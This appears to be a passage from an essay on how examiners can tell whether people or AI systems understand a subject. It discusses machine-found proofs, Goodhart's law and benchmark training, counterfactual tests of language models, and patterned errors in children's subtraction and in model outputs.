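The question defeated Robbins and other mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune, searched for about eight days and found a proof that the rules are enough. With no stored proof to retrieve, EQP used fixed procedures to derive one equation after another, discarding those that were too long, until it reached a condition that the mathematician Steve Winker had already shown would settle the question. Hardly anyone would say that EQP understood Boolean algebra, since it carried out an enormous search using a strategy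 that people had supplied.

Solving an open problem therefore rules out recall much more firmly than it rules out search. To tell search from understanding, one could count the dead ends the solver explored, much as ARC Prize counts actions, or test whether the solver can use the idea behind the proof on a related problem. Unlike EQP, a language model can be asked to describe that idea in words, but its description may not match how it found the proof. Mathematicians can avoid relying on the description by checking whether the idea works on other problems.

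Whether people can learn from such a proof is a separate question. A proof-checking program can confirm that the theorem is true, but on Hamami and Morris's account people understand the proof only when they can reconstruct the plan behind it. EQP's proof was short enough to check but hard to follow, and the mathematician Louis Kauffman later rewrote it in a special notation to make it understandable. People may be able to learn a new method from a machine's proof even if the machine found the proof by search. A system with an excellent model of a subject might also produce a proof from which people learn only the result.

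### When the marker becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them to control the economy. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, also applies to exams. Suppose 90% of students who understand a subject pass a test, and 20% of the others do. Students who understand are then 4.5 times as likely to pass. If coaching raises the pass rates to 95% and 80%, they are only about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so passing becomes very weak evidence of understanding.

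Hestenes and colleagues warned that students could memorise the answers to the Force Concept Inventory and so skip the reasoning the questions are meant to prompt. Only teaching staff can download the test from PhysPort, a website for physics teachers. AI developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to a school preparing pupils for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar problems.

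Training for a test can also produce the ability the test is meant to measure. Mazur's exams included many conceptual questions like those he used in class, so his students had reason to practise them. Their higher marks on such questions could have come from learning a new set of recipes. They also did better on an old exam made up entirely of calculations, which is more convincing because the new teaching had spent less time on calculation.

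The same check is useful for machines. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores could reflect a general improvement in learning, practice on similar games, or both. Tasks that developers haven't specifically trained for can help distinguish these explanations, and Epoch's trials suggest that the improvement is uneven across tasks. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming. Outsiders can't tell how much of this difference reflects what each company chose to train for.

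### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

Researchers have also cited failures on unfamiliar problems as evidence that AI systems don't understand. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer argued in 2023 that these systems' brittleness (their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation) is a key sign that they lack understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference makes sense if the concept of understanding developed to track robust competence.

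The inference works well for Mazur's students. They could read the question about the bulbs and had plenty of relevant practice, so a wrong prediction about the current most likely came from a wrong idea of current. The inference is weaker when something else could easily have caused the failure. Suppose 20% of systems with a good model fail an altered problem, and 80% of the others do. A failure then lowers the chance that a system has a good model from 50% to 20%. If a poor setup raises those failure rates to 70% and 90%, a failure lowers the chance only to 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings but kept the same network. Much of its apparent brittleness had come from the loss of its earlier reasoning.

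If networks are often patchworks, as Freeborn argues, then brittleness on one kind of problem counts mainly against understanding of that kind. Mitchell and Krakauer were also describing the systems of 2023. Anyone who accepted their argument then should count the later success on unfamiliar games as evidence of understanding, at least for problems of that type. The misread experiment at Epoch shows that their argument still applies to other kinds of problems.

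An examiner can learn more from a failure by asking follow-up questions. Hestenes interviewed 16 new graduate students in physics and found that three of them clearly did not understand Newton's third law. He led each of them to notice and correct every mistake using only questions. A student who can correct an error after a few questions already has much of what she needs to understand the law, while one who has learned only a procedure would probably need someone to teach her the concept first.

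## What answers to counterfactual questions and patterns of error show

Some follow-up questions are about what would happen if the problem were different. Someone with an inner model can change one part of it and work out the result. If her answer is wrong, the mistake may show which part of the model is faulty.

### What it takes to answer "what if?"

James Woodward's account of explanation is built on counterfactual questions. To explain an outcome, one has to say what it depends on, and therefore how it would have differed under other conditions. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a generalisation can do this without being a law of nature. It only has to be invariant, meaning that it would still hold under some relevant range of changes. For example, "More water makes this plant grow taller" can explain a plant's height even though the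 rule fails in a flood.

Suppose a clockmaker's pendulums are between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long, and each has a bob that weighs 1 kilogram per metre of length. Four rules predict how many seconds these pendulums take to swing back and forth, all to within a hundredth of a second. The last is the standard formula for small swings, which physics.info derives, where g is the local strength of gravity. The rules give very different answers once someone changes the pendulum:

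| Rule for the period | 1.1 m, from the workshop | 1 m with a 4 kg bob | 4 m with a 1 kg bob | 1 m on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + weight of bob | 2.10 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 + length | 2.10 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.006 × √length | 2.10 | 2.01 | 4.01 | 2.01 |
| 2π√(length/g) | 2.10 | 2.01 | 4.01 | 4.94 |
| *Correct answer* | *2.10* | *2.01* | *4.01* | *4.94* |

The rule about weight is only a correlation. It works in the workshop because heavier bobs hang on longer strings there, but changing the bob doesn't change the period, so the rule explains nothing. The rule "1 + length" explains a little, since it correctly predicts the effect of making the string slightly longer or shorter, but only the full formula works on the Moon.

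### Why more answers make an explanation deeper

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this idea to say why some explanations are deeper than others. They list seven ways one generalisation can be more invariant than another, and two of them appear in the table. The square-root rule is deeper than "1 + length" because it holds for a wider range of lengths. The full formula is deeper still because it includes gravity, which the square-root rule treats as fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest including such a variable may be the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. Their own example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which would give wrong answers on Mars. Newton's laws give the right ones because they include the planet's mass and radius.

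They deny that an explanation gets deeper just by applying to more things. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and" produces a statement that covers both stones and gases, but it adds nothing to the explanation of why a stone took three seconds to fall. Similarly, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. This short statement covers an enormous amount of data but doesn't show what the temperature depends on.

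This conflicts with part of Queloz and Beckmann's definition, in which understanding is deeper if the model applies to a wider range of data. Newton's laws count as deep on either view, because they cover moons and tides as well as stones and show what Galileo's law depends on. But Hitchcock and Woodward seem right that only showing what Galileo's law depends on helps to explain why a stone falls as it does. Short descriptions of many facts are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than they look, unless the person can also say what would change the facts.

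A deeper theory can also predict less accurately. A formula that a farmer fits to one farm's records may predict the height of that farm's plants better than a general theory of plant growth, even though a botanist could use the theory to answer many more questions about what would happen under other conditions. An examiner who tests only forecasts might then rate the farmer's understanding above the botanist's.

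Some critics think the account overvalues detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, they argue that we can always answer more "what if" questions with a lower-level description, so an atom-by-atom account of the pendulum would always be the deepest. Woodward's later work suggests the reply that once we know the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity, the positions of the atoms in the string make almost no further difference to the period, so we can leave them out.

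Hitchcock and Woodward also suggest extending the account to mathematical proofs. They cite the philosopher Mark Steiner, who held that an explanatory proof lets us see how the theorem would change or fail if we replaced the object it describes with another. An examiner who changes one of the logical rules in the soundness proof asks this kind of question.

### Machines that had to follow a changed rule

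Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with a background rule changed. For example, in base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 26 is 62. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models they tested. When it reasoned step by step, its scores included these, in per cent:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
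|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (in base 9) | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swap places) | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Work out the result of a program (lists start at 1 instead of 0) | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows (premises contradict common sense) | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task. To check that the models had understood the changes, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9 or where the bishops now start. GPT-4 correctly answered 90% of the base 9 questions and all of the chess questions, so misunderstanding the instructions can explain only a small part of these drops.

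GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that its success depended partly on how often it had seen similar sums. But after seeing 16 worked examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9. There are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers to add in that base, so the examples can't have supplied many of the answers. GPT-4 must have had, or quickly picked up, a method that it could adapt. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can both reason and recite.

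A changed rule also makes a task harder in ways that have little to do with understanding. The solver has to remember the new rule at every step and resist an old habit, and sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. People who have added in tens since childhood would presumably make mistakes in base 9 too, which wouldn't mean they don't understand addition. Wu and colleagues expected people to do worse under time pressure but to catch up if they had enough time. They didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's drop in performance people would also show.

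These results are out of date, since the leading models of 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But even GPT-6 Astra often failed at tasks with invented rules when it could answer questions about those rules, so asking a model to follow a changed rule throughout a longer task may still be a useful test. As with GPT-4, a failure could come from the difficulty of the task rather than a poor grasp of the rule.

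### Answers that nobody can check

An examiner can check an answer about how a pendulum would swing on a longer string by lengthening the string and timing the swing. But suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and someone asks whether she would have recovered without it. In a large trial, half the patients who took the drug recovered, and so did half of those who didn't. The drug may do nothing, in which case this patient would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering, in which case she would have stayed ill without it. No trial of this kind, however large, can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The same limit applies to what Nayebi can infer from an agent's choices.

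An examiner can't check the answers to many "what if" questions in history and law against what happened, so she has to judge whether an answer fits what she already believes and sounds like something an expert would say. For example, historians have written a great deal about whether the First World War would have broken out if nobody had killed Archduke Ferdinand. A student or a language model can learn from their work to reply that some other crisis would probably have started the war, without being able to work out the consequences of any other change.

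Even when answers can be checked, a learned style may be enough to answer the usual questions correctly. "Longer strings swing more slowly" always gets the direction right, and "what about on the Moon?" is a standard textbook question. Questions that ask for a number, or change something textbooks rarely change, are harder to answer this way. Someone who understands the formula could work out that a one-metre pendulum's period falls from about 2 seconds to about 1.8 seconds in a lift accelerating upwards at 2.2 metres per second squared, and that the pendulum doesn't swing at all in a freely falling lift.

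Training a model on counterfactual questions makes it harder to tell whether its good answers show understanding. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models with feedback on their answers to such questions, then tested how far any improvement carried over to other problems. Without a test on other problems, better answers might reflect only practice.

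When nobody can check answers to counterfactual questions against the world, an examiner can still check whether they contradict each other. If a student says that the war would have happened without the assassination, and later says that preventing the assassination would have prevented the war, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction, because a false account of the war's causes can also be consistent.

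### Faulty rules in children's subtraction

Patterned error, the last of Queloz and Beckmann's markers, should appear where a model's assumptions fail. For example, the pendulum formula assumes small swings. When a pendulum swings out to 30 degrees on each side, its true period is about 2% longer than the formula predicts, and at 90 degrees it is about 18% longer.

The best-known evidence of patterned errors comes from children's arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) developed a computer system to explain why a pupil makes a mistake. According to *MalruleLib* (2026), a project on errors in mathematics, they treated many mistakes as the result of small changes to a correct procedure, and used these faulty procedures to predict further mistakes.

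One common faulty rule is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil who follows it calculates 52 − 28 as 36, because 5 − 2 is 3 and 8 − 2 is 6. She gets 58 − 23 right, since no borrowing is needed. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a test for AI tutors, includes a pupil whose answers to eight subtraction problems all fit this rule. The pupil gets the two problems without borrowing right and the other six wrong. A tutor who says that the pupil was careless can't explain why the errors fall exactly where borrowing is needed. If a careless pupil made six errors at random, the chance that they would fall on exactly those six problems would be 1 in 28. If each problem also had ten plausible wrong answers, all equally likely, the chance that all six errors would match the rule as well would be 1 in 28 million.

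Brown and Van Lehn report that diagnostic programs had analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of such rules. They proposed that pupils make these errors by improvising when they reach a step they don't know how to do. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, observed that such programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Kurt VanLehn also found that some pupils switch from one faulty rule to another. Some errors are slips, which a pupil may not repeat on the same problem the next day.

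A single error isn't enough to tell whether someone slipped or followed a wrong rule. *MalruleLib* describes children who think 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3. The same rule would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but so would other causes. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the rule also predicts the model's answers to other comparisons, including those where the rule gives the right answer.

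Language models can also be made to follow a faulty rule. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) includes a task in which a model plays a pupil called Raphael, who uses the column rule and calculates 325 − 74 as 351. This is an unusual changed-rule test because a model that can subtract correctly has to answer as if it could not.

### A wrong model, or none

Raphael's answers follow a pattern, but they don't suggest that he has any model of what subtraction does. He subtracted from 325 and got a larger number, which he would probably have noticed if he had connected the digits with quantities. He seems to apply a procedure to the digits, column by column. The psychologist Robert Siegler, whom Corwin Connect quotes, wrote in 2003 that children who lack understanding often develop flawed procedures, which lead to systematic errors. This contradicts Queloz and Beckmann's claim that an agent without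 understanding "fails erratically". A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is a simpler counterexample, since its errors are regular and it understands nothing about weight.

False beliefs about motion look more like a wrong model. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. A ball that rolls out of a curved tube travels in a straight line, but many students drew it continuing to curve. In another study, about half the students thought that a ball dropped by someone who is walking falls straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls. McCloskey argued in 1983 that such errors come from a theory, similar to one held by medieval scholars, that setting an object in motion gives it an internal "impetus" that gradually fades. People can use the theory to make predictions about objects they have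 never seen, and it works fairly well for a box pushed across a floor, which soon stops because of friction.

Later results cast doubt on how unified this theory is. In 1986 Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that students did better on a problem about water leaving a curved hose than on one about a ball leaving a curved tube. Students who applied a single theory of motion should have made the same mistake on both problems. They may have remembered what water does and used the idea of impetus only for the less familiar case. The physicist Andrea diSessa has argued that intuitive physics generally consists of many small pieces rather than a theory.

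Counterfactual questions can help distinguish a wrong model from a faulty procedure. A teacher could ask Raphael whether someone who has 325 sweets and gives away 74 will have more or fewer than before. If he says "fewer", he understands something about quantities but hasn't connected it with the written procedure. A student who believes in impetus can say what would happen if the ball were faster or the tube longer, and her wrong answers should be consistent with each other. A consistent fault is good evidence of a consistent procedure, but it takes further questions to find out whether the procedure represents anything in the domain.

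### Are the errors of AI systems systematic or erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are. Their method divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 251. Raphael answers 351 every time, so his bias is 100 and his variance is 0. Another pupil answers 151 half the time and 351 the other half. Her average is correct, so her bias is 0, but her variance is 100², or 10,000. Both pupils have the same total error, but his is entirely systematic and hers is entirely erratic.

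The researchers gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and calculated what share of the error came from variance. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions and repairing software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger this share became. It was also larger in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't just due to harder questions taking longer.

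In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy.

These results don't necessarily show that models understand less as their tasks get longer, because understanding a subject doesn't prevent slips, and slips accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time. The slips will come in different places on each attempt, so the results will vary. An accountant adding a long column of figures by hand has the same problem. Errors may also make attempts longer, because a model that has gone wrong may keep going to try to recover. Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate the causes. Accumulated slips are a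 less likely explanation for erratic errors on short, easy problems, so those errors are stronger evidence against understanding.

Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model gives the same wrong answer when asked the same question again, while Brown and Burton looked for one rule that accounts for a pupil's answers to different questions. A model that had memorised a misprinted table would repeat its errors exactly, but no rule would connect them. Low variance in a model's answers therefore doesn't show that it has a faulty theory, or even a faulty procedure that it applies to new cases.

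The two kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging several attempts reduces erratic error. Hägele and colleagues found that the variance of o4-mini's answers to science questions fell in proportion to the number of attempts they averaged. If squared bias is 4 and variance is 16, averaging 16 attempts cuts the total error from 20 to 5. Averaging is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. It also doesn't help with Raphael, who will answer 351 all 16 times. But his teacher can predict exactly which problems he will get wrong, and can trust him with the rest until he learns to borrow.
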